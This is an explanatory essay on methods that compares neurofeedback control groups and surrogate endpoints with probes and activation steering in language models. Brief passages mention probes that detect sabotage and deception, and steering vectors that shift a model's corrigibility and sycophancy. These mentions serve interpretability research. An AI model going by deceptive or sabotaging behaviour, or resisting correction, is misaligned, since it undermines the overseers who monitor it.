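# Sham Controls in Neurofeedback and Causal Claims About Features Inside AI Models

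## Neurofeedback, model activations and the question they share

In neurofeedback training, people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. Psychiatrists and neuroscientists study it as a possible treatment for depression, anxiety and other disorders. In activation steering, a method from artificial intelligence research, researchers add a chosen set of numbers to a language model's internal state while the model is producing text and observe how the output changes. Researchers use both methods to argue that a particular internal signal is responsible for a particular behaviour.

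In *Paving the way for precision treatment of psychiatric symptoms with functional connectivity neurofeedback*, Taylor, Oka and colleagues (2026) trained 68 people with mild depressive symptoms to lower the coupling between two brain regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. Among the 44 who trained on consecutive days, those whose coupling fell further tended to report a larger drop in brooding, a form of rumination that involves passively dwelling on low mood (r = 0.42). Changes in anxiety were not correlated with changes in coupling (r = −0.03).

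The claim about a model comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities, then added a vector associated with the word "blissful" to the model's activations where the text named certain activities. The model then chose those activities more often, and their average rating rose by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Under the usual chess formula, a rise of that size would take a player from winning half their games against an opponent to winning about 77% of them.

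These findings do not directly show that the coupling drives rumination or that the "blissful" vector captures something that drives the model's choices. People who spend five days in a scanner, earning money for good scores, may also expect to feel better, and that expectation could reduce brooding while the coupling falls alongside it. Taylor and colleagues did not count symptom reduction alone as success, because symptoms can fall for several reasons, including the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change when they know they are being studied. Similarly, a vector that changes the model's answers when researchers add it may play no part in how the model normally produces answers. Each signal is at least a marker, meaning that it correlates with the symptom or behaviour. Both fields face the question of whether it is also a causal target, meaning that changing it without disturbing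 other causes would change the behaviour.

### What happens in a neurofeedback session

Neurofeedback needs a measurement fast enough to show people while they train. The cheaper option is electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. EEG follows changes within milliseconds but shows only roughly where in the brain they arise. Software splits the recording into frequency bands, and the training typically rewards more or less activity in one of them. In *Infraslow Closed-Loop Brain Training for Anxiety and Depression (ISAD)*, a trial with 60 women, the researchers targeted rhythms of 0.1 cycles per second or slower and estimated which part of the signal came from regions such as the posterior cingulate. Practice varies a good deal, and Oprea, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Neurofeedback for Major Depressive Disorder*, found no standardised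 protocol in clinical use.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires a large scanner. It tracks the oxygen content of blood, which rises in a brain region shortly after the neurons there become more active. At *Neurofeedback Intervention Development*, a workshop of the US National Institute of Mental Health, one speaker described the result as "a 3D movie of the brain in action", and another put its resolution at a few millimetres. But the signal is delayed because blood responds slowly. *Whole-brain Mechanism of Neurofeedback Therapy* (Misaki, Tsuchiyagaito and colleagues, 2023) estimates that its feedback signal reflected the state of the brain six to eight seconds earlier.

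Taylor and colleagues trained functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two regions, rather than the activity of a single region. The correlation is close to +1 when the two signals rise and fall together, close to 0 when they vary independently, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. It does not show that one region acts on the other, because a third region could drive both. Breathing and heartbeat can also leave traces in both signals, so Misaki and colleagues removed such noise during the scan. The team's earlier proof of concept, *Depressive symptoms reduce when dorsolateral prefrontal cortex-precuneus connectivity normalizes after functional connectivity neurofeedback*, chose the connectivity between these two regions as a marker because their activity is less negatively correlated in patients with melancholic depression than in healthy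 people.

The protocol began with a day of random feedback, which gave the researchers each participant's usual correlation and its spread. Everyone went through this day, so it served as a baseline and not as a comparison group. Training filled the next four days. In each trial the participant rested briefly and then had 20 or 40 seconds in which to "somehow" change their brain activity, with no instruction beyond the remark that different strategies might work for different people. A computer took two seconds to calculate the correlation r for that period and to convert it into a score from 0 to 100. If μ is the participant's baseline average and σ its standard deviation, then r = μ + σ earned 0 and r = μ − σ earned 100. A straight line between those two points gives

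score = 50 × (1 − (r − μ)/σ).

Suppose a participant's baseline correlation averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A trial at 0.30 would score 0, a trial at 0.10 would score 50, and a trial at −0.10 would score the maximum of 100. Participants saw their score as a green circle and tried to make it larger than a red circle that marked the baseline.

Participants also earned money for high scores, which reinforced the feedback on the display. On top of a fixed daily bonus of ¥500, some earned ¥100 for each point their daily average was above 75, and others earned ¥50 for each point above 50. An average of 80 therefore earned an extra ¥500 under the first schedule and ¥1,500 under the second. The participants did not know that the schedules differed.

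Misaki and colleagues analysed a trial with 43 depressed patients in which the feedback instead arrived during the mental work. Patients looked at negative words about personal traits, 25 seconds each, and tried to regulate the thoughts the words provoked. Those given real feedback got a positive signal whenever the coupling decreased between the posterior cingulate and the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back and side of the brain. Each eight-minute run contained three 100-second blocks of this task, and patients completed three training runs in a single session. In both designs the learning may work partly by reinforcement, in which a brain state that happens to earn a good score becomes more frequent, even if the person cannot say what they did to produce it.

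### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors that reach it and adds the update to them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Engineers call the running vector the residual stream. Its values at a given layer, written h, are the activations discussed here. Later layers work from whatever the stream contains, so editing it changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) points out. An experimenter can copy the activations exactly, without the blur or delay of a brain scan.

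Copying the numbers does not show what they represent. Many researchers assume that a model represents a property of the text, such as its sentiment, as a direction in the space of activations, and that the further h extends along that direction, the more of the property is present. Such a property is called a feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the features for which researchers have reported directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) treats the idea that features correspond to directions as a hypothesis.

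To read a feature, researchers train a probe. They collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, run the model on all of them, and record the activations at a chosen layer. The probe is then a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant,

s = w · h + b,

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, describes the fitting. Each transcript carries a label y, which is +1 if it contains a falsehood and −1 if it does not, and the training procedure adjusts w and b to make the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) as small as possible. This quantity is close to zero when s is large and has the same sign as the label, and it grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The language model itself stays frozen throughout, so the training cannot alter the activations that the probe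 is learning to read. The resulting score is a readout. A simpler readout skips the training and projects h onto a direction that the researchers already have, as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does to score traits while a model plays economic games.

A readout of a model's activations plays the same role as the neurofeedback score in the scanner, since both reduce a large recording to one number. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) draws this parallel.

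Steering uses a direction to change the activations. The early method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built the vector from a single contrast, for example by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". A single pair also differs in ways that have nothing to do with sentiment, and averaging over many pairs reduces this noise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions. One of them asked the model whether it consented to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. The researchers ran the model twice on each question, once with the letter for the target behaviour at the end and once with the other letter, and recorded the activations at the letter. The steering vector is the difference between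 the two averages:

v = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it).

While the model generates text, the researchers replace the activations at one layer with

h' = h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. In a toy model with only two numbers per activation, averages of (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it would give v = (2, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 would then move an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 4). Panickssery and colleagues made this addition at every token after the user's prompt. The recipe is still common: *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as the simpler and well-supported choice, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) takes the same two formulas as its starting point.

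The effects can be large but are uneven. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification, was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. The vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, hardly worked on the same kind of test. The score was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Its effect could be more noticeable in free text. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, a smaller Llama 2 model praised the idea with α = 2 and advised against it with α = −2.

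*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that the target trait usually peaked at low to moderate values of α and then declined, while coherence fell steadily as α grew. Some changes in a steered model's answers may therefore reflect general damage to its processing, regardless of what the vector was supposed to represent.

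The emotion study combined reading and steering. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the patterns that dominated the activations on emotionally neutral text. Across 64 activities, the readout of the "blissful" vector correlated with the model's choices at r = 0.71, and that of "hostile" at r = −0.74. The researchers then steered half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" produced the gain of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" produced a loss of 303. Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering closely followed the earlier correlations (r = 0.85). This agreement is better evidence than a correlation alone, because a vector could predict choices without changing them when steered. It does not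 show exactly what the vectors contain, and the researchers think they probably still include some accidental properties of the stories.

### Who changes the signal

In neurofeedback, the participant changes the signal, while the experimenter controls only the display and the reward. Misaki and colleagues stress that the training relies on the participant's own effort, and that the participant cannot perceive which brain activity the feedback represents. Any strategy the participant tries, such as counting backwards or thinking of a holiday, will also change many other signals. The trained signal itself may not change. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, average scores rose reliably over the training days in only one of three groups, the one that trained on consecutive days under the more generous reward schedule. Researchers therefore have to check for target engagement, which is evidence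 that the intervention changed the intended signal.

In steering, the experimenter changes the signal directly. Adding αv to the activation h changes a linear score w · h + b at that position and layer by exactly α(w · v), without any effort, expectation or learning by the model. The experimenter can also repeat a run with everything else held constant, whereas a person can't go through the same training session twice. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added αv at layer 40 and always selected the model's most probable next token. This removed chance from the output, so any difference between two steered responses came from α alone. The paper also included a run with α = 0 to catch differences introduced by the software.

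This control ends at the layer where the experimenter intervenes. The remaining layers process the altered activations, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the result depends on the state to which the vector is added and on the computation that follows. The experimenter also knows the numbers in v far better than their meaning. A vector built from questions in which option C was the desired answer might push the model towards the desired judgment or only towards the letter C. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these two effects. A neurofeedback researcher must first find out whether the signal changed and what else changed with it. Someone who steers a model is instead unsure what the added vector represents and whether the model relies on anything like it when the vector isn't added.

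## Signals that predict and signals that cause

Researchers who connect a marker with an outcome may be making any of three claims. The first is that the marker predicts the outcome, so its value in a patient or on a prompt helps them guess what the patient will report or how the model will answer. The second is that the marker changes when the outcome changes, within the same patient or between nearly identical prompts. The third, and strongest, is that changing the marker changes the outcome.

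The evidence on the brain coupling that Taylor and colleagues trained supports the first two claims but does not establish the third. A participant who slept better that week might have shown both lower coupling and less brooding without either causing the other.

On the interventionist account of causation, a signal X causes an outcome Y if some intervention that changes X, but not the influences on Y that bypass X, would change Y. Adding a vector to a model's activations is an intervention, but it may also change those other influences. Neurofeedback trials have the same problem.

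*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) draws similar distinctions for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on inputs like those in the probe's training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after researchers alter the parts of the input that the property depends on. A probe can pass the weak test and fail the strong one because it has learned something that merely accompanied the property in the training data. The model might ignore even a strongly decodable property when it chooses an action, so researchers must test steerability separately.

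### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medical researchers often rely on surrogate endpoints, markers such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as stroke or death. Trials that measure a surrogate usually need fewer patients and finish sooner. One of the best-known failures of surrogates concerns heart attack survivors. In *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recalls that by the 1980s a large body of research had linked frequent premature heartbeats in these patients to a high risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the premature beats, and the mechanism looked plausible because such beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart no longer pumps properly (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands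 of prescriptions, and many thought a trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway. It randomly assigned patients whose premature heartbeats the drugs could suppress to either a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reported the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

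The premature beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, yet more patients died. The beats may still have been harmful, since the drugs may have prevented some deaths by suppressing the beats and caused a larger number in another way. The investigators could not identify the mechanism. In *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, the biostatistician David DeMets says that a surrogate must predict the clinical outcome and capture all the effects of the intervention on that outcome. The premature beats predicted death but did not capture all the drugs' effects on it.

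The same gap appears in cancer research. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* observes that candidate surrogates usually predict outcomes when researchers compare individual patients, but less often when they compare treatments. For example, patients whose tumours disappear may live longer than other patients, even when a drug that makes more tumours disappear does not lengthen survival. This can happen because the treatment affects survival directly, or because unmeasured differences between patients affect both the tumour and the prognosis.

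Some surrogates do work. Lauer points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also lower the risk of stroke, heart attack or early death. CAST also covered a narrow group of patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended its result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. The trial shows that a drug can move a good predictor in the desired direction and still do harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Likewise, even strong evidence that neurofeedback changes a signal and that the signal predicts an outcome does not establish that the signal causes the outcome.

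### A model with two activations

A very small artificial model shows how the same problem can arise inside a network. Suppose that a property z of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable, is either +1 or −1. The model has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and both copy the property. The output y depends only on h₂:

h₁ = z, h₂ = z, y = 2h₂.

A probe that reads h₁ is right every time. Its readout also always changes with the output, because both follow z. But if an experimenter changes h₁ from −1 to +1 and leaves h₂ alone, the readout flips while the output stays at −2.

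Now suppose that the experimenter builds a steering vector from the difference between averages. The average activation is (1, 1) on favourable reviews and (−1, −1) on unfavourable ones, so v = (2, 2). Adding αv changes the output to

y = 2(z + 2α) = 2z + 4α.

With α = 1, an unfavourable review now produces the output of a favourable one. Only the second entry of v contributed to this, and the first entry, half of the vector, is inert. The results for an unfavourable review are:

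| Vector added | Readout of h₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −2 |
| (2, 0) | +1 | −2 |
| (0, 2) | −1 | +2 |
| (2, 2) | +1 | +2 |

An experimenter who tried only the full vector would see the readout and the output rise together at every value of α. This would look like good evidence that h₁ drives the output, with target engagement confirmed and a smooth response to the dose. The experimenter would discover the mistake only by changing the two activations separately.

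Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this kind of split in a real model, Gemma 2 9B. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and examined an existing probe for truth. They broke the probe's direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. They ranked these features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's preference between the two answers. The top 200 features on each list had only 22 in common, though chance would have given two or three.

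The researchers then removed groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The probe's readout shifted more when they removed the probe-only features (a relative shift of 0.24) than when they removed the shared ones (0.05).

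The two groups are less clearly divided than in the toy model. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only features also had a considerable effect. Part of the original gap came from how the researchers picked the probe-only features, since a feature can align with a probe but rarely be active. Features selected with activity taken into account flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as the 16 features closest to the probe's direction.

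### Controls for probes

Researchers who study language had worried about probes well before steering became common. A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the model's activations contain little beyond the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activations for a word and assigns one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it the same in every sentence. These tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

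selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Accuracy on the real tags barely differed, so only the control task showed how much the more flexible neural network could memorise. The control could also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

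*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls, but objected that the control task gives only one tag to a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Memorising each word's tag is then the best possible solution, and the task may be too unlike real language for a fair comparison. Later researchers have adapted the idea of a control to their own confounds. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when the researchers copy it into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis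 still outperformed it.

A selective probe is good evidence that the activations contain the property in accessible form, but no evidence that later layers use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property for a task by removing the property, which should make the model worse at the task if it does. They trained a linear probe for the property on activations from the language model BERT, deleted the directions that the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted an equal number of random directions.

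In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and got about 94% right. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information, which took up 585 directions, lowered this to 12.3%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.5%. Removing that many directions was very damaging even when they were random, so the intact model's accuracy would be a misleading baseline. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, but deleting this information left word prediction at 94.2%, marginally higher than before. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, the same deletion lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

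Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation (0.085) with the damage done by deleting the property. Six points are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general. The phrase result is more persuasive, because phrase boundaries were easy to read but deleting them made hardly any difference. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might already have used phrase boundaries in layers before the deletion.

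### Recent gaps between reading and control

Steering experiments have since produced further cases. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper, perhaps hoping to break even, and fewer after a loss they have settled. The researchers wrote 756 pairs of prompts that described an outcome as either still open or closed, and recorded the activations of Gemma 3 4B at layer 18. The difference between the average activations for open and closed outcomes gave them a direction, which they used to read the activations and to steer the model.

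It worked as a readout. The prompt about a closed outcome scored higher than its partner in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that also asked the model to make a decision. As an independent check, another model, DeepSeek, wrote 40 more pairs. The readout correctly ordered 92.9% of the 28 descriptive pairs and 75.0% of the 12 decision pairs.

The decision prompts asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. Before the researchers accounted for differences between prompts, such as the topic and the sum of money at stake, a rise of one standard deviation in the readout went with a wager 84 francs larger. Afterward, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, differences in the readout were almost uncorrelated with differences in the wager (r = 0.07) or the risk level (r = 0.001). The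 apparent prediction therefore came mostly from the mix of prompts.

Steering did not change the decisions much either. Walsh and Barkett scaled the direction to unit length and added it at strengths from −50 to +150. At every strength, including the negative one, the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs and the median change was zero. About a quarter of the answers were unusable or had no usable match, partly because steering disrupted the required format.

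Bas and Novak asked whether a wider separation between the examples with and without a behaviour predicts that the resulting vector will steer better. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation had no detectable relation to how strongly the steered model showed the trait (r = −0.045, or 0.2% of the variation explained). With 50 data points, the 95% interval around that correlation runs from roughly −0.32 to 0.24, so a modest relation remains possible. The paper describes the separation in two ways, once as a distance between activations and once as a difference in trait scores. It also measures the level of the trait under steering, not the change from the unsteered model, so a trait that the model shows anyway would count as a success.

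Their experiment with the amount of data supports the same conclusion more directly. As they added examples, the raw distance between the two averages shrank and steering improved. Small samples can exaggerate the distance between groups, so the most widely separated vector may just be the noisiest one. The kind of behaviour mattered more. For personality traits, steered answers averaged 90.8 out of 100, slightly above the 87.9 for a plain instruction to the same model. For imitations of public figures, they averaged only 51.4, while the instruction scored 89.1.

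Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared reading and control using mathematical concepts. He built vectors for concepts such as "group" and "metric space" with the same basic method that Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotions. He then used them to steer two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, while they answered questions unrelated to the concept, such as how many seconds there are in a week.

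Gangloff measured the effect of steering in two ways. For the readout, he ran the finished text through the model again and projected the activations onto the concept vector. He turned steering off for this pass so that the added vector could not raise the score directly. He also gave a separate language model the steered and unsteered texts, unlabeled, and had it judge which was more about the concept. To test how sensitive both measures were, he inserted real sentences about the concept into unsteered text.

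One inserted sentence that never named the concept raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations. The judge also favoured the edited text, with a net score of +0.33, where +1 means it always picked the edited text and 0 means it had no preference. Steering raised the readout further, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge's net score was between 0.00 and 0.01, and it called the two texts the same in 95 to 98% of comparisons. Steering therefore changed the text in a way that raised the readout but that the judge did not recognise as the concept. Simple word statistics separated texts on different concepts better than the concept vectors did, so one possible reason is that the readout responds to phrases that often accompany a concept without being about it.

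In texts about a closely related concept, however, adding a vector to the 7-billion-parameter model raised the frequency of the concept's name from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 occurrences per 100 words. The judge did not notice the addition, but in the sensitivity test on such texts it had reacted only to names, so we can conclude little from its failure to notice.

Gangloff also offers a geometric explanation for why a concept vector can detect a concept well but do little to promote its name in the model's output. For each concept he computed a writing vector, the direction that most raises the probability of the concept's name. If a concept vector has cosine c with the writing vector, adding it at strength α moves the activations only αc along the writing direction. For mathematical concepts the typical cosine was 0.01 to 0.02, so the concept vector would need to be 50 to 100 times stronger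 than the writing vector to promote the name equally well, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. For emotions the average cosine was higher, at 0.06 to 0.09. This is consistent with the much larger effects that Sofroniew and colleagues obtained with emotion vectors, although the two studies used different models and measured different outcomes.

### When an intervention fails

None of these null results proves that the model doesn't use the property. Sometimes the intervention is too weak or is applied at the wrong layer, and sometimes other parts of the model compensate for it.

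Steering strength is hard to set because the useful range is often narrow. In Gangloff's experiments on the 32-billion-parameter model, steering below about 15% of the typical length of an activation had no effect on the readout, and steering at 85% badly degraded the text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction from which a linear readout perfectly recovered whether a statement was true. Steering along it at up to 8.6% of the typical length had no consistent effect over 1,000 trials. But the model had answered none of these trials truthfully without steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthful answers. It also does not show what stronger steering would do.

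Walsh and Barkett argue that a weak push cannot explain their result. If the push were in the right direction but too small, reversing it should at least reverse the effect, yet a strength of −50 raised the average wager just as +50 did. This argument would be convincing if the effect were large enough to stand out from the noise, but they give no confidence intervals, and random variation could hide a real effect of a few francs. On the decision prompts, the readout differed by 137 on average between closed and open outcomes. If they measured it along the same unit-length vector that they added, a strength of 50 supplied just over a third of the natural difference, and only positive strengths in their test exceeded that difference.

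The weak effect in their positive control raises another doubt. They asked the model directly whether each outcome was realized or on paper, which the direction should affect if it affects anything. Steering at +100 raised the share of "realized" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%. The model's accuracy stayed close to chance with or without steering, and some prompts contained the instruction twice by mistake. Because steering had so little effect on the most closely related judgment, its failure to change the wagers is hard to interpret. Gangloff's null result is stronger, because the inserted sentences showed that the judge could detect a change of the relevant kind and size.

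The choice of layer matters because a property can be readable at almost every layer but influential at only a few. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes on the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B could read the property under study at every layer. Restricting a probe to a single direction narrowed the range only to layers 0 through 15, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. High probe accuracy at a layer is therefore a poor guide to where to intervene. Walsh and Barkett steered at one layer and only at the last token, and they list a search over layers as the most important next step. Bas and Novak also used a single layer. Gangloff tried several layers, along with other variations such as holding the readout at a fixed value, but none made the text more about the concept, according to the judge.

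Compensation is the most awkward reply to rule out. Researchers have often seen that when they delete one component of a model, later components change in ways that preserve part of the behaviour. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the preference for the correct answer. They then varied the strength λ of the true-or-false signal in these neurons, where λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Within this range the contribution E of a typical later component followed a straight line:

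E = a + γλ,

where a and γ are constants for that component. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes against the signal even when nobody has intervened. Suppose that a neuron contributes 4 units to the correct answer and a counterweight has a = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. Normally the counterweight contributes −1, for a total of 3. With the signal removed it contributes +0.5, so the total falls by 2.5 instead of 4. An experimenter would underestimate the neuron, although no backup had switched on.

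Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 responded to the signal in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may be unusually high because they chose components with an evident connection to words for truth and falsity. Even with the counterweights, reversing the signal in the one or two key neurons removed more than half of the preference for the correct answer. Such compensation makes it risky to infer a small role from a small effect. It is a less convincing explanation for an effect of zero, because the opposing contributions would have to cancel almost exactly.

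A steered model can also correct itself partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the user's question. In one trial, Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by describing standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to the mathematics with the steering still on. It restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered trials. Four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%, and the team found no such restarts in 7,892 trials without steering.

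The model can do part of this recovery without detecting the added vector, because it can read its own off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than a steered model did. They counted only corrections that the model stated, so unstated corrections could be more common. Stated corrections are still much too rare to explain why the typical wager in Walsh and Barkett's experiment did not change.

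## What sham and yoked feedback hold constant

The baseline day in Taylor and colleagues' study can't show how much brooding would have fallen without the later training. Only a comparison group can show that, and what its results mean depends on what its members do instead of the training.

In *Consensus on the reporting and experimental design of clinical and cognitive-behavioural neurofeedback*, Ros, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues (2020) sort the reasons people may improve during a neurofeedback trial into five groups. Training the chosen brain signal may itself help. The setting may also help, with its advanced equipment and hours of contact with a trainer. Factors common to most treatments, such as mental exercise and the placebo response, may help too. Test scores can rise because people have taken the test before. Finally, some people recover or get worse regardless of treatment.

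### Subtracting the sham group

For a comparison between two groups, three terms are enough:

improvement with real feedback = S + E + N.

S is the specific effect of training the chosen signal, E is the improvement due to expectation and effort, and N is natural change, including practice at the tests. Sham feedback looks real but does not depend on the trained signal of the person who sees it. Participants who receive it should get everything except S:

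improvement with sham feedback = E′ + N.

Random assignment makes N equal in the two groups on average. It can't guarantee the same for expectation and effort, because these may change once participants see the feedback. Subtracting one group from the other gives

difference = S + (E − E′),

which equals the specific effect only if E and E′ are the same.

Suppose that a trial measures improvement in points on a depression scale, and that the training contributes 3 points, expectation and effort 5, and natural change 2. If blinding works, meaning that participants don't know which feedback they have, the difference comes out right. If sham participants realise that their feedback is fake, and expectation and effort then give them only 2 points, it does not:

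| Situation | Real feedback | Sham feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding works | 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 |
| Sham participants catch on | 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 |
| Sham participants catch on, and the training does nothing | 0 + 5 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |

A useless treatment with failed blinding thus produces the same 3-point difference as an effective treatment with successful blinding. The difference can also understate a treatment's effect. If the task is so hard that people with real feedback become discouraged, and E falls to 3 while E′ stays at 5, the effective treatment's difference shrinks to 1.

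The subtraction also assumes that the parts add up, but Ros and colleagues point out that they may strengthen or weaken one another. If the patients in the example had only 8 points to lose, the real group would improve by 8 points and the sham group still by 7, so the difference would be 1. Or the training might work only for people who expect it to, because only they keep practising. A difference of 3 would then be correct for hopeful volunteers but too large for sceptical patients. Comparing two groups can't show whether this is happening, because both expect to benefit. Researchers would need four groups to vary the feedback independently of what they tell participants about it.

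Some trials never subtract the sham group's gain from the real group's. They report that the real group improved significantly and the sham group did not, and treat this as a difference between the groups. But an average gain of 5 points could be statistically significant while a gain of 4 points just misses, even though the groups differ by only 1 point. CRED-nf, the checklist for neurofeedback studies by Ros and colleagues, therefore makes a direct comparison between the groups essential.

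### What each comparison removes

Sorger, Scharnowski and colleagues (2019), in *Control Freaks*, review the comparison groups that neurofeedback researchers use and conclude that no single one deals with every rival explanation. The main options are:

| Comparison | What its participants do | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Wait, or continue their usual care | Natural change and practice at the tests | Expectation and effort |
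| Synthesised feedback | Try to control a computer-generated signal | Expectation and effort, if the signal is convincing | Unequal success, unless researchers match it |
| Yoked feedback | Try to control a replay of someone else's session | Expectation and effort, including the effect of seeing success | Whether participants notice that they have no control |
| Unrelated brain signal | Learn to control a different region or rhythm | The benefit of controlling any brain signal | Whether the two signals are equally easy to control |
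| Opposite direction | Push the same signal the other way | Expectation and effort, which should not produce opposite effects | Whether the mental strategy would work without feedback |
| Strategy without feedback | Practise the same mental technique | The effect of the technique alone | Expectation, and the motivation that feedback provides |

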